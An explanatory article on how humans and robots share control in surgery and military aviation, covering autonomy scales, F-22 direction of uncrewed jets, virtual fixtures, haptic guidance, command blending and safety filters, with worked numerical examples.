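# Human-Robot Teaming in Surgery and the Military: Coordination, Failure and Safety Assurance

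## What is a human-robot team in surgery and in the armed forces?

A human-robot team is a person and a robot that work on the same task and share control of it. How they divide control varies widely. A surgeon may guide every movement of a robotic instrument, or may approve a plan and then watch while a machine cuts bone. A soldier may steer a drone by hand, or may assign it an area to search and turn to something else. Military writers often use the broader term human-machine teaming. *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (Atlantic Council, 2023) uses it to include software without a physical form, such as programs that pick out objects in surveillance images. Human-robot teaming is narrower because it covers only machines that move and can therefore injure someone directly.

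The standard example in surgery is the da Vinci Surgical System, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table, watches a camera view of the inside of the patient's body and moves a pair of hand controls. Instruments inserted through small incisions repeat the surgeon's hand movements and stop when the hands stop. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, a review by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, calls this arrangement, in which the machine makes no decisions of its own, transparent teleoperation.

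In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 Raptor, a crewed American fighter, directed an uncrewed YFQ-44A jet in flight. Anduril built the YFQ-44A for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, under which the US Air Force wants 500 combat-ready semi-autonomous aircraft by 2032. According to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, the pilot gave high-level directives that software on board the YFQ-44A interpreted and carried out. The Air Force has not disclosed which manoeuvres the jet flew, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) gives examples of directives from an earlier flight, in which an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet, to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, fly a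 combat air patrol and carry out simulated engagements.

### Who senses, decides, acts and can stop

A person is in charge in both scenes, but the surgeon and the pilot do quite different work. The difference becomes clear when we ask who assesses the situation, who decides what to do, who does it, and who can stop it.

| Arrangement | Who senses | Who decides | Who acts | Who can stop the action |
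|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The person, through the robot's cameras and sensors | The person | The robot, which follows the person's movements continuously | The person, simply by ceasing to move |
| Shared control | Both | The person chooses the aim; an automatic controller limits or corrects the movement | Both, on the same movement at the same time | The person, and the controller within its limits |
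| Supervisory control | Mostly the robot, while the person watches | The person sets the goal; the robot works out how to reach it | The robot | The person, given enough warning |
| Full autonomy | The robot | The robot | The robot | Possibly nobody, since no person has to be watching |

Dental implant surgery offers a simple example of shared control. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes systems in which the clinician holds the drill throughout while a robotic arm steadies it and constrains its path. The constraint is a virtual fixture, a boundary or path in software that limits or steers a tool. A formula in the controller determines how strongly the fixture pushes back. In other dental systems, the clinician first places the arm in the patient's mouth by hand, and the robot then drills by itself. This passing of control from person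 to robot, or back, is called a handover, and it changes the control arrangement during the procedure.

Under supervisory control, a person plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, diagnoses what has gone wrong, intervenes where necessary and learns from the result. Full autonomy removes the need for any of this while the machine is working. It is rare in medicine but arguably exists. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, point to the cardiac pacemaker and the implantable defibrillator, which sense, decide and act on a patient for years with no clinician in the loop. However, each of these devices does a much narrower job than performing an operation.

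A person with the right to stop a robot needs situation awareness to know when to use it. This means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a pilot who sees an uncrewed jet turn left must also know whether it is avoiding a threat or has misread an order, and where it will be in half a minute, to judge whether to intervene. In teleoperation, the operator has some of this knowledge automatically because they initiate every movement. A supervisor has to get it by watching the robot or from what it displays.

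### Scales of autonomy and what they leave out

Engineers have long tried to put these divisions of labour on a scale. An influential early version, by Sheridan and Verplank, had ten steps, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A radar display that identifies approaching aircraft automates the first two and leaves the rest to the pilot. An autopilot that holds a chosen altitude carries out a decision the pilot has already made.

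Parasuraman and his co-authors intended the model as a design tool. They wanted designers to judge each choice first by its effect on the person's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking too little because the machine usually works) and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. They put the effects on people first because automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of their work.

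The YFQ-44A's level of automation differs across the functions in this model. Its software carries out nearly all of the actions, since the F-22 pilot does not fly it. The pilot and software share the selection of decisions, with the pilot choosing the task and the software choosing the manoeuvres that fulfil it. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. In a summary of the test, the U.S. Air Force emphasised that it had retained human oversight of weapon release. Earlier trials had checked in simulation that the aircraft executed its operator's commands precisely, according to the service's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The Air Force has published too little about the software to show how far it automates the acquisition and analysis of information.

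Surgery has its own scale. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy, on the example of those for self-driving cars:

- Level 0, no autonomy. The robot follows the user's commands. A teleoperated robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements still belongs here, because its output is the motion that the surgeon wants.
- Level 1, robot assistance. The surgeon keeps continuous control while the robot gives mechanical guidance, for example through a virtual fixture.
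- Level 2, task autonomy. The surgeon starts a specific task and the robot performs it. In suturing, the surgeon indicates where the stitches should run, then monitors the robot and intervenes as needed. Control is now discrete instead of continuous.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The robot generates strategies for a task, and a person selects or approves one. The robot can then work without close oversight.
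- Level 4, high autonomy. The robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor, much as a trainee surgeon operates under a senior one.
- Level 5, full autonomy. The robot performs an entire operation and needs no human. In 2017 Yang and his co-authors placed such a machine in the realm of science fiction.

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classifies 49 surgical robots found in the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale. The robots received clearances between 2015 and 2023. The paper puts 42 of them at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3, the highest level any of them reached. One of the three is the TSolution One, a hip and knee robot from the American company Think Surgical. Its planning software designs a procedure for the individual patient's anatomy,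 and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

These figures are less certain than they look, because experts grade the same machine differently. Attanasio and colleagues put the da Vinci at Level 0. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, puts it at Level 1, although it also describes a device whose every movement the surgeon controls. The grades differ because of a small change in the scale. Lee and colleagues start theirs at Level 1, so that level includes both plain teleoperation and real mechanical assistance. Their finding that 86% of cleared robots are at Level 1 therefore does not show how many of those robots assist the surgeon at all.

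Researchers disagree more widely about bone milling. Gumbs and colleagues grade it at Level 4, while Lee and colleagues grade the TSolution One at Level 3. The two groups seem to use different criteria. Lee and colleagues require a Level 3 robot to generate a strategy for the particular patient. Gumbs and colleagues consider who carries out the step that alters tissue, which in milling is the robot, even if it follows a programmed sequence. Attanasio and colleagues instead distinguish automatic systems, which behave predictably and make only small adjustments, from autonomous ones, which can re-plan when conditions change a lot. By that test, a robot that mills to an approved plan would count as automatic.

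None of these groups has made a mistake, but a single number cannot carry all the information. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the international technical report on autonomy in medical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, describes a system by four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the execution. Unlike "Level 3", this description shows that software generates the TSolution One's plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the execution.

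A higher level of autonomy also does not mean that the robot does more to the body. Among the devices that Lee and colleagues list, the AquaBeam is at Level 2 and removes prostate tissue with a robotically controlled waterjet. The Mona Lisa is at Level 3 because it proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy, but its robot positions a needle guide and a stopper. Most people would worry more about the waterjet. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that levels of autonomy do not fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure.

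Another objection applies to all of these models, including the one from 2000. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a colleague, Kaber, that models of automation levels based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The models' predictions then fail to match what researchers observe in real workplaces. This is a reason to use levels to describe a machine's design, and to look elsewhere for an account of how people and machines work together.

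### What a partner must be able to do

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, asked what people require of each other when they coordinate, and how far machines meet the same requirements. Coordination rests on what they call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. Drivers on a road keep such a compact. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital may break its rules, and turns on the hazard lights to warn others that the car's behaviour is no longer predictable. Klein and colleagues judged that no automation then in existence or in prospect could enter fully into such an agreement. That judgement deserves some caution because it predates software that can discuss a plan in ordinary language, but the requirements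 themselves concern coordination and do not depend on the state of the technology.

Partners must be able to predict each other's actions because neither can plan its next step without some idea of what the other will do. In a classic failure from airliners, the flight management system, the computer that steers an aircraft along its programmed route, can leave experienced pilots wondering what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Making the machine more intelligent does not necessarily solve this problem. Klein and colleagues observe that a machine that adapts to its operator may become harder to predict, and that the operator may then be reluctant to adapt to the machine.

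They must also be directable, meaning that each must be able to change what the other is doing as conditions and priorities change. An uncrewed jet can fail to meet this requirement even when its software works, if the order does not reach it. The F-22 strictly limits its radio emissions to stay hard to detect, which has made full communication difficult even with other crewed aircraft, as FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* explains. The problem is worse for an uncrewed jet that depends on direction. Klein and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: setting explicit bounds on the machine's behaviour that people can alter while it works. Bounds set before take-off still hold when the radio is silent, but people need the link to alter them.

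Common ground is the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that allow partners to understand each other's signals. Maintaining it takes work. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned to check. By contrast, when ice builds up on one wing and the aircraft begins to pull to one side, an autopilot compensates without alerting the crew. The crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot is close to the limit of what it can correct, and then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control.

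In the icing problem, an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to go off too early, so that the crew hears constant warnings, or too late to be of use. Before the automation fails, the crew needs someone or something to judge that it is nearing its limits and tell them, as a good human co-pilot would.

### How the two settings differ

A da Vinci operation couples person and robot about as tightly as possible. The surgeon works on one patient, who is usually sedated, corrects the instrument continuously, and sees the effect of each movement almost at once. Military teams are more loosely coupled. The F-22 pilot assigns a task to the other jet, which carries it out without the pilot's direct control and perhaps out of sight. Because of this difference, a wrong movement of a surgical instrument reaches tissue within a fraction of a second, while a misunderstanding about a task in the air can grow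 for minutes before anyone notices it.

The number of machines differs as well. In the "loyal wingman" concept described by the Atlantic Council, one pilot controls the tasks of a handful of relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. Each additional aircraft takes up more of the pilot's attention. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology forecasters, name this overload as one reason armed forces want machines that need less direction. Another is that such machines can carry on without their operator when communications fail, for example when the enemy jams the radio. Surgeons who operate from a console in the same building have little reason to fear a lost link. Long-distance surgery would change that, and Attanasio and colleagues expect such systems to need some autonomy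 to bridge delays and interruptions.

Military teams also face an opponent who may deliberately deceive their sensors, whereas surgical teams deal with tissue that may bleed or shift unexpectedly. Rickli and colleagues describe current AI-enabled systems as brittle, prone to surprising failures and vulnerable to spoofing (feeding a machine false signals) and other deliberate attacks. A robot that coordinated well with its pilot in a test may therefore do worse against an opponent who has studied how it works.

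Failure also has different consequences in the two fields. Armed forces expect to lose machines, and Rickli and colleagues cite reports that Ukraine was losing more than 10,000 drones a month. A surgical team can't treat its patient as expendable, but it can often stop the robot and have a surgeon at the patient's side continue by hand. A pilot lacks that fallback because an aircraft that loses contact has to keep flying. Someone must therefore decide in advance where it will go and what it may do on the way.

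Public evidence is more detailed for surgical robots than for the F-22 flights. Outsiders were able to classify 49 surgical robots individually from FDA records. Public information about the F-22 flights comes largely from announcements by the Air Force and the manufacturers, which don't include a count of the orders that a jet misread or failed to carry out. The announcements are enough to establish that a pilot can direct an uncrewed jet in a planned test, but not how often this would work in combat.

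Surgery and the military, however, share some of the same arrangements. A surgeon who watches a TSolution One mill a hip is a supervisor, like the F-22 pilot. A surgeon at a da Vinci console is a teleoperator, like a soldier who steers a small drone by hand over a video link. A finding about how well people supervise a machine may therefore carry over between the operating room and the cockpit, provided that it does not depend on the quality of the link, the number of robots or the absence of an enemy.

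## How do a surgeon and a robot share control of one instrument?

A surgeon at a da Vinci console makes every decision, but software processes the surgeon's hand movements before the instrument moves. Depending on the design, the software may only smooth those movements, or it may steer the instrument by itself for as long as the surgeon holds down a button. The methods differ most in what happens when the surgeon's movement conflicts with the one the software computes. With some methods the tool only slows down, with others the surgeon feels a push, and with at least one the tool can move in the opposite direction from the hand.

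### Filtering the hand's movement

In teleoperation, the hand controls have no mechanical connection to the instrument, so a controller can scale down the surgeon's movements. *Surgical and Interventional Robotics* (Hager, Okamura and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual method. The controller multiplies the hand's velocity by a scaling factor and drives the instrument's motors to reduce the difference between the result and the instrument's actual velocity. With a factor of 0.2, a 10 mm hand movement becomes 2 mm at the tip, and any tremor shrinks in the same proportion.

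A low-pass filter can remove more of the tremor. Natural hand tremor is a small oscillation of roughly ten cycles a second, whereas most deliberate movements in surgery are much slower. The filter lets slow changes through and suppresses fast ones, so it removes much of the tremor and keeps most of the intended movement. However, stronger filtering makes the instrument lag further behind the hand.

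In cooperative control, the surgeon and the robot hold the same tool, so the robot can remove tremor without a console. A sensor in the handle measures how hard the surgeon pushes, and the robot moves the tool at a speed proportional to that push. *Cooperative vs. Teleoperation Control of the Steady Hand Eye Robot* (2023) gives the control law V = KF for one such robot, built for eye surgery, where F contains the three forces and three torques that the hand applies, V contains the resulting velocities, and K is a table of constant gains. The robot is stiff and heavily geared, so a trembling hand cannot shake it directly. According to Hager and colleagues, steady-hand robots cut tremor from about 100 micrometres with a handheld instrument to about 10.

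Cooperative control converts the force of the surgeon's push into speed, so at a low gain a firm push moves the tool slowly and finely. It cannot scale distances, because the hand gripping the tool must travel as far as the tool does. Micron, a handheld tool from Carnegie Mellon University, instead lets the surgeon move the whole device freely while small motors inside it move the tip relative to the handle to cancel tremor.

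These filters are not programmed with a separate goal, so they can conflict with the surgeon only when a deliberate movement is so quick that they treat it as tremor.

### Virtual fixtures

A virtual fixture uses knowledge of the task, which a tremor filter lacks. In *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007) compare it to a ruler. A person with a ruler draws a straighter line more quickly but still decides where the line begins and ends. They distinguish guidance fixtures, which help the tool along a path or surface, from forbidden-region fixtures, which keep it out of a volume.

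On a cooperative robot, a guidance fixture works by making the gain depend on direction. One compact way to write the rule is:

v = c(D + t(I − D))f

Here f is the force of the surgeon's hand and v is the velocity of the tool. The constant c sets how fast the tool moves for a given force. D is a projection that keeps the part of the force that points in a permitted direction and discards the rest. I is the identity, which leaves a force unchanged, so I − D keeps the part that D discards. The number t, between 0 and 1, sets how soft the fixture is.

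Suppose the surgeon pushes with f = (3, 4) N, only the first axis is permitted, c is 2 mm/s per newton and t is 0.1. The permitted part of the force is (3, 0) N and the remainder is (0, 4) N. The rule multiplies the remainder by t, which gives (0, 0.4) N, and adds the permitted part to get (3, 0.4) N. Multiplying by c gives a velocity of (6, 0.8) mm/s.

Without the fixture, the tool would have moved at (6, 8) mm/s, about 53 degrees off the permitted axis. With the fixture, it moves less than 8 degrees off. The surgeon can still leave the path, but needs ten times the usual force to do so at the usual speed. At t = 0 the fixture is hard, so the tool cannot be pushed sideways at all, and at t = 1 the fixture has no effect. *Vision-Assisted Control for Manipulation Using Virtual Fixtures* (2004) applied both hard and soft versions to work at scales from millimetres down to micrometres, using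 cameras to supply the geometry.

The permitted direction changes along a curved path, so the controller recalculates D as the tool advances. In *Spatial motion constraints* (2003), Marayong, Li and colleagues built fixtures from a set of preferred directions that software can prepare beforehand or derive from sensor data during the task. One preferred direction keeps the tool on a line, and two keep it on a surface. In *Spatial Motion Constraints for Robot Assisted Suturing Using Virtual Fixtures*, Kapoor, Li and Taylor used this kind of guidance to help a surgeon drive a curved needle at awkward angles without repeated attempts.

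Under this rule, v is zero whenever f is zero, so the tool stops when the surgeon stops pushing. A fixture of this type can therefore restrict a movement but not start one.

#### Boundaries for cutting bone

The best-known clinical use of virtual fixtures is in joint replacement. In the knee systems that Hager and colleagues describe, Acrobot and Mako, the robot holds the cutter and the surgeon moves it by hand. The virtual fixture follows the outline of the planned implant. The surgeon can cut in any order and at any pace inside the outline, but the robot stops the cutter from crossing it. The American company Stryker now sells Mako, which remains in clinical use.

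The rule needs a small change to enforce a boundary, because the projection D treats both directions along an axis the same way, and a surgeon who has reached the edge must be able to pull back. The controller therefore removes only the part of the movement that leads into the forbidden region.

The boundary is only as accurate as the system's estimate of the bone's position. Software sets the boundary on a scan taken before the operation and must then match the scan to the patient on the table. If the match is off by 2 mm, the robot will precisely enforce a boundary in the wrong place, and the surgeon will feel nothing unusual. Abbott and colleagues list camera resolution, calibration, changing light and blocked views among the sources of such errors.

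The robot's flexibility causes a further error, because a tool mounted on slightly springy joints can cross a boundary even though the motors have stopped correctly. Abbott and colleagues reproduced this with a spring between a motorised stage and the tool. They found that the controller could keep the tip out of the forbidden region if it shifted the boundary to allow for the robot's momentum and the behaviour of the user's hand.

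#### Fixtures on teleoperated robots

The hand controls of a system like the da Vinci are light and move easily, and the software controls the forces on them rather than their velocities. In such a system, a forbidden region is usually a virtual wall that behaves like a spring with a damper. The wall pushes back only after the tool has entered it, and pushes harder the deeper the tool goes. If its stiffness is 1 N per millimetre, a steady push of 3 N moves the tool 3 mm into the wall.

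Designers can make the wall only so stiff, because the controller measures and responds at intervals, and a very stiff wall can start to vibrate. Abbott and colleagues asked users with large and small hands to try to make the wall vibrate, and recorded the highest stiffness at which they could not. The wall also stores energy like a spring, so it can push the tool in an unwanted direction, which the rule for cooperative robots forbids.

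The designer must also decide where to put the wall. Abbott and colleagues found that a wall at the surgeon's hand controls works best against commands that lead into the forbidden region, while one at the patient's side works best when something disturbs the instrument.

When a fixture is misplaced, the surgeon has to work against it. Stronger guidance made users slower when they had to leave a guided path to reach a target beside it, as Abbott and colleagues expected. Soft fixtures, which give way when pushed, make sense where the geometry is uncertain, and Hager and colleagues report that a medium level of guidance then served operators best in mock microsurgery. But a soft boundary around a vital structure defeats its purpose because the instrument can still cross it, and Abbott and colleagues doubt that such a boundary should be called a forbidden region.

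### Haptic shared control

In haptic shared control, the robot applies a force to the surgeon's hand, which the surgeon can follow or resist. The surgeon also feels a spring-like virtual wall as a force on the hand, but the wall applies it only at a limit. Haptic shared control can also apply force throughout a movement and towards a goal.

On MiroSurge, a research platform of the German Aerospace Center, the surgeon moves a motorized input device, and an instrument on a robotic arm follows. In *Continuous Transitions between Levels of Autonomy based on Virtual Fixtures*, Hagmann, Hellings-Kuß and colleagues define a path for the task, such as the path from a ring to its peg, and surround it with a virtual cylinder. The instrument moves freely inside the cylinder. When it leaves, the software connects it to the cylinder's wall with a virtual spring that pulls on both the instrument and the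 surgeon's hand.

The surgeon sets the strength of the support by changing the cylinder's radius. The software multiplies the largest radius the task allows by a number between 0 and 1. If that largest radius is 5 mm, a setting of 0.2 lets the instrument move freely within 1 mm of the path. The surgeon alone still moves the instrument along the path.

The same mechanism covers task autonomy. The software reduces the radius to zero and adds a constant force along the path, which tows the instrument forward. Any force the surgeon applies along the path adds to or subtracts from the towing force, so the surgeon can speed the robot up or slow it down without leaving the autonomous mode. Hagmann and colleagues tested this by towing a simulated instrument with 2 N into a virtual wall. The instrument slowed and stopped once the wall's resistance balanced the towing force. Their experiments show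 that the mechanism works, but they don't establish that surgeons perform better with it.

Other groups are trying similar guidance on the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the robot. *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026) compares two forms of haptic guidance with manual control in a task where the user must avoid touching a wire. The operator sees only a flat monitor, which makes depth hard to judge, so a guiding force could help. One hypothesis is that guidance improves the operator's sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts, though strong guidance could just as easily weaken it.

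When the surgeon and the robot push in different directions, the larger force prevails. A designer can therefore guarantee that the surgeon can override the robot by capping the robot's force well below what an arm can comfortably resist. The surgeon also feels the conflict by hand, often before the tool has moved far. A slow communication link weakens that advantage because the surgeon feels the force late.

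#### Guiding force and tissue force

Haptic guidance is easy to confuse with force feedback, but *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by purpose. Haptic guidance shows the surgeon where to move, while force feedback lets the surgeon feel, through the hand controls, the resistance that the instrument meets in the patient.

A robot can provide force feedback without a force sensor. When something resists the instrument, the instrument lags behind the position commanded by the surgeon's hand, and the size of the lag gives an estimate of the force. However, friction and inertia in the robot also cause lag, and Hager and colleagues explain that they often mask the tiny forces of contact with tissue. A sensor on the instrument is more accurate, but it must be small, safe inside the body and able to survive sterilisation. In cooperative robots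 for microsurgery, such sensors have allowed designers to amplify force more than 60 times, enough for a surgeon to feel contacts of 5 millinewtons, about the weight of half a gram.

Earlier da Vinci models gave the surgeon little or no feel for the tissue, and surgeons learned to judge tension by eye. The da Vinci 5, which the FDA cleared in 2024, offers instruments that measure pushing and pulling forces at the tissue and reproduce them at the hand controls. This force feedback is in clinical use, but it does not make the da Vinci 5 a shared-control robot, because the surgeon still chooses every movement.

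The value of haptic feedback was still in doubt when Battaglia and colleagues reviewed it. They found that it improved performance in many research prototypes and simulators, but they also found poor fidelity and users who disliked the sensation. *Manual, Joystick, or Haptic Control* (2026) compares manual catheter navigation with three robotic controllers, partly to isolate what haptic feedback contributes.

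### Blending two commands

Haptic shared control combines forces at the hand. Blending combines commands in software, after they have left the hand. In its simplest form:

u = (1 − a)u_human + a u_robot

The command that reaches the tool, u, is a weighted average of the surgeon's command and the robot's. The weight a on the robot's command ranges from 0, where the surgeon has full control, to 1, where the robot does.

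Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, then at Carnegie Mellon University, set out a general version of this method in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). Their central proposal was that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in its intent inference, the estimate of what the person is trying to do. For example, when a surgeon starts to steer towards one of two neighbouring vessels, the movement fits both equally well, so the software assigns each a probability of one half and keeps *a*, the robot's share, near zero. As the hand turns towards the left vessel, that target's probability rises, and *a* rises with it up to a limit the designer has chosen.

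When the inference is right, blending reduces the surgeon's errors. Suppose the target lies straight ahead and the surgeon moves towards it at 10 mm/s but drifts sideways at 3 mm/s. The robot commands 10 mm/s straight ahead. With a = 0.6, the forward speed stays at 10 mm/s and the drift falls to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 mm/s. The surgeon reaches the target more directly and may not notice that the software helped.

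Now suppose the robot has picked the wrong target, one that lies behind the tool. The surgeon commands +10 mm/s and the robot −10 mm/s. With the same weight, the result is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2 mm/s, so the tool moves backwards while the surgeon's hand moves forwards. The surgeon would have to command 15 mm/s to hold the tool still, and 40 mm/s to move it forwards at the intended 10 mm/s. A surgeon who meets an unexpected reversal near a blood vessel is unlikely to respond by moving four times as fast, and doing so would be dangerous because the tool would leap forward as soon as the robot's share fell.

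The software can make this error even when its confidence is high, because it assigns probabilities only to the targets on its list. If the surgeon turns to deal with a bleeding vessel that is not on the list, the movement may still fit one listed target much better than the others. The software's confidence in that target then rises, which increases the robot's share of control when its assistance is least appropriate.

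The surgeon may also struggle to recognise blending, because by itself it puts no force on the hand. The only sign is that the tool moves differently from the hand. A similar problem appeared outside surgery in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), where people used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot past obstacles with help from probabilistic shared control. Some noted that the software occasionally overrode their commands, and 2.7% of runs ended unfinished as a result.

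Designers can set the robot's share of control in several ways. *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026) compares three of them with manual control in a model of branching blood vessels. One keeps the share at 0.5 throughout. Another sets it to 0.7 during normal travel and to zero within 5 mm of the goal, so the person alone makes the final approach. The paper's proposed method continuously adjusts the share to the context.

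Each choice changes the outcome of a conflict. If the person and the robot gave equal and opposite commands of 10 mm/s, a robot share of 0.5 would leave the tool motionless, and a share of 0.7 would move it at 4 mm/s against the person's command. Suddenly dropping the robot's share to zero can also jolt the tool. With a share of 0.7, if the person commands 4 mm/s and the robot 10 mm/s in the same direction, the tool travels at 8.2 mm/s until it reaches the 5 mm line, then abruptly slows to 4 mm/s. A gradual change avoids the jolt but makes it harder for the person to know how much control they have at any moment.

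### Splitting the movement and delegating a stretch

A designer can give the surgeon and the robot separate parts of the movement instead of averaging their commands. Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, built both this arrangement and temporary delegation into a robot that steers a guidewire. Clinicians use the wire to guide catheters through the arteries to a clot in the brain. Its movement is easy to divide because whoever controls the wire can only push or pull it and twist it from the outer end. Twisting aims the tip at a branch, and pushing sends it in.

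An AI controller that had learned navigation only in simulation provided the assistance. It received the current and earlier positions of three points near the wire's tip, the target's location, and its own last action, but no map of the vessels. The clinician sat in a separate control room, watching an X-ray image of a 3D-printed model of a patient's arteries and moving a slider to push and twist the wire.

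In the mildest form of assistance, a display next to the X-ray image recommended a direction and amount of movement while the clinician did all the steering. In two further modes the AI controlled one of the two movements:

- AI rotation: the AI twists the wire, and the clinician pushes it.
- AI translation: the AI pushes the wire, and the clinician twists it.

These modes divide authority very unequally, and the better arrangement leaves the clinician in charge of pushing, the movement that commits the wire to a branch. A clinician who controls the pushing can wait until the AI has turned the tip towards the correct branch, so bad aim has no effect until the clinician pushes. Participants described working this way. When the AI does the pushing, it controls when the wire enters a branch, and the clinician must have the tip aimed correctly by then. Participants found that coordination difficult,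 and runs failed when the AI trapped the wire in the wrong vessel.

In delegation, the clinician hands both movements to the AI for a time. Fischer and colleagues fitted a red button that the clinician had to hold down for the AI to steer. This is a hold-to-run control, or dead-man switch, which stops the machine from acting when the person lets go for any reason. In one version, the AI took over at a fixed point and steered from the aortic arch, where the great arteries leave the aorta, to the right common carotid artery in the neck. In the other, the clinician chose where the AI started and stopped.

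When they had the choice, clinicians most often pressed the button at the start, in the aortic arch. They tended to release it near a fork where the wire easily enters the artery to the arm by mistake. Releases also clustered inside the internal carotid artery in runs where the target was the neighbouring external carotid artery. Clinicians probably often took back control after seeing the wire enter the wrong vessel. That is a reasonable way to use an imperfect assistant in a plastic model, but in a patient the wire would already have entered the wrong vessel.

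The button makes clear who has control, but the clinician may still notice an error too late. The AI keeps steering after a wrong turn until the clinician releases the button, so its speed limits of 40 mm/s of travel and 180 degrees of rotation per second matter for safety. At full speed, the wire travels another 20 mm if the clinician takes half a second to react.

The instrument can also make an unwanted movement when the surgeon takes back control. If the surgeon's input device stayed still while the robot worked, its position may no longer correspond to the instrument's. The instrument would then jump if the controller made it match the surgeon's hand. Hagmann and colleagues cite earlier work that compensates for this offset at the handover. Their own system shifts control gradually by narrowing or widening the cylinder around the path, and it requires the surgeon to acknowledge each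 change of level.

### Safety filters and learned assistance

A safety filter leaves the surgeon's command alone unless that command would soon bring the tool too close to a limit. Many designs use a control barrier function, a formula that measures how much room is left before the limit. Let h be the distance between the tool and a vessel that it must not touch. The filter then requires that h shrink no faster than a chosen constant g times h itself. For a tool moving straight at the vessel, this means:

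approach speed ≤ g × h

If g is 2 per second and the surgeon commands 8 mm/s towards the vessel, the permitted speed at a distance of 10 mm is 20 mm/s, so the command passes unchanged. The filter begins to act at 4 mm. It reduces the speed to 6 mm/s at 3 mm, to 1 mm/s at 0.5 mm, and to zero at contact. It never restricts sideways movement or retreat. In three dimensions, and with several limits at once, the software searches many times a second for the command that is closest to the surgeon's and satisfies every limit.

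A hard virtual fixture stops the tool at the boundary, whereas a barrier function slows it as it approaches. The barrier function also doesn't have to guess the surgeon's goal, so it avoids the worst failure of blending. However, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) point out in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* that its protection depends on assumptions. The software must predict how the tool will respond to a command, which is difficult when a human hand and a robot push on it together. There must also be a command that satisfies every limit, and there may be none when the tool is caught between two moving structures.

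Zhang and colleagues instead had the robot learn when and how hard to push. The person and the robot both push on one simulated tool, and their forces add up. Each can apply at most 0.04 N along each axis. The robot's learned policy chooses the direction and strength of its push sixty times a second. The robot learned by trial and error to guide the tool past an obstacle and back onto its path. Some versions received penalties for going too close to the obstacle, and others treated the obstacle as an explicit constraint during learning.

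Each version of the robot trained with a partner, either a simple controller that pulled the tool along the path like a spring or a second learning program that adapted together with the robot. Zhang and colleagues then froze the robot's policies and paired them with two real operators, who steered the simulated tool through a hand-held device.

The choice of training partner had a large effect on how the forces combined. One penalty-trained policy that had learned alongside the adaptive program opposed the real operators in 99.7% of the moments when both sides were pushing noticeably. The best-aligned policy, which had trained with the spring-like partner and an explicit constraint, opposed them in 26%. These percentages are weak evidence about surgeons in general, because the study had only two operators and one task, and it reconstructed the operators' forces from their movements instead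 of measuring them. Still, they point to a plausible risk that two programs that learn together will settle into habits that work for each other but not for a human operator.

### When the surgeon and the software differ

A surgeon's chances of correcting the software depend on whether the surgeon can notice its errors and overrule it. The methods of sharing control rank differently on these two abilities.

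| Method | Whose command prevails | How the surgeon perceives a conflict | What the system must sense correctly | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion scaling and tremor filtering | The surgeon's, apart from very quick movements | As a slight lag | The hand's movement | Clinical |
| Hard virtual fixture | The boundary | As firm resistance | Positions of tool and anatomy | Clinical for bone and dental implants |
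| Soft virtual fixture | The surgeon's, with extra effort | As mild resistance | Positions of tool and anatomy | Mainly laboratory |
| Haptic shared control | That of the side that pushes harder | As a push on the hand | Position of the tool and the right path | Laboratory |
| Blending | Depends on the robot's share | Only by watching the tool | The surgeon's intention | Laboratory |
| Split movements | Each side's, in its own part | By watching the tool | Positions of tip and target | Laboratory for guidewires |
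| Hold-to-run delegation | The robot's until the surgeon lets go | By watching the tool | Positions of tip and target | Laboratory for guidewires |
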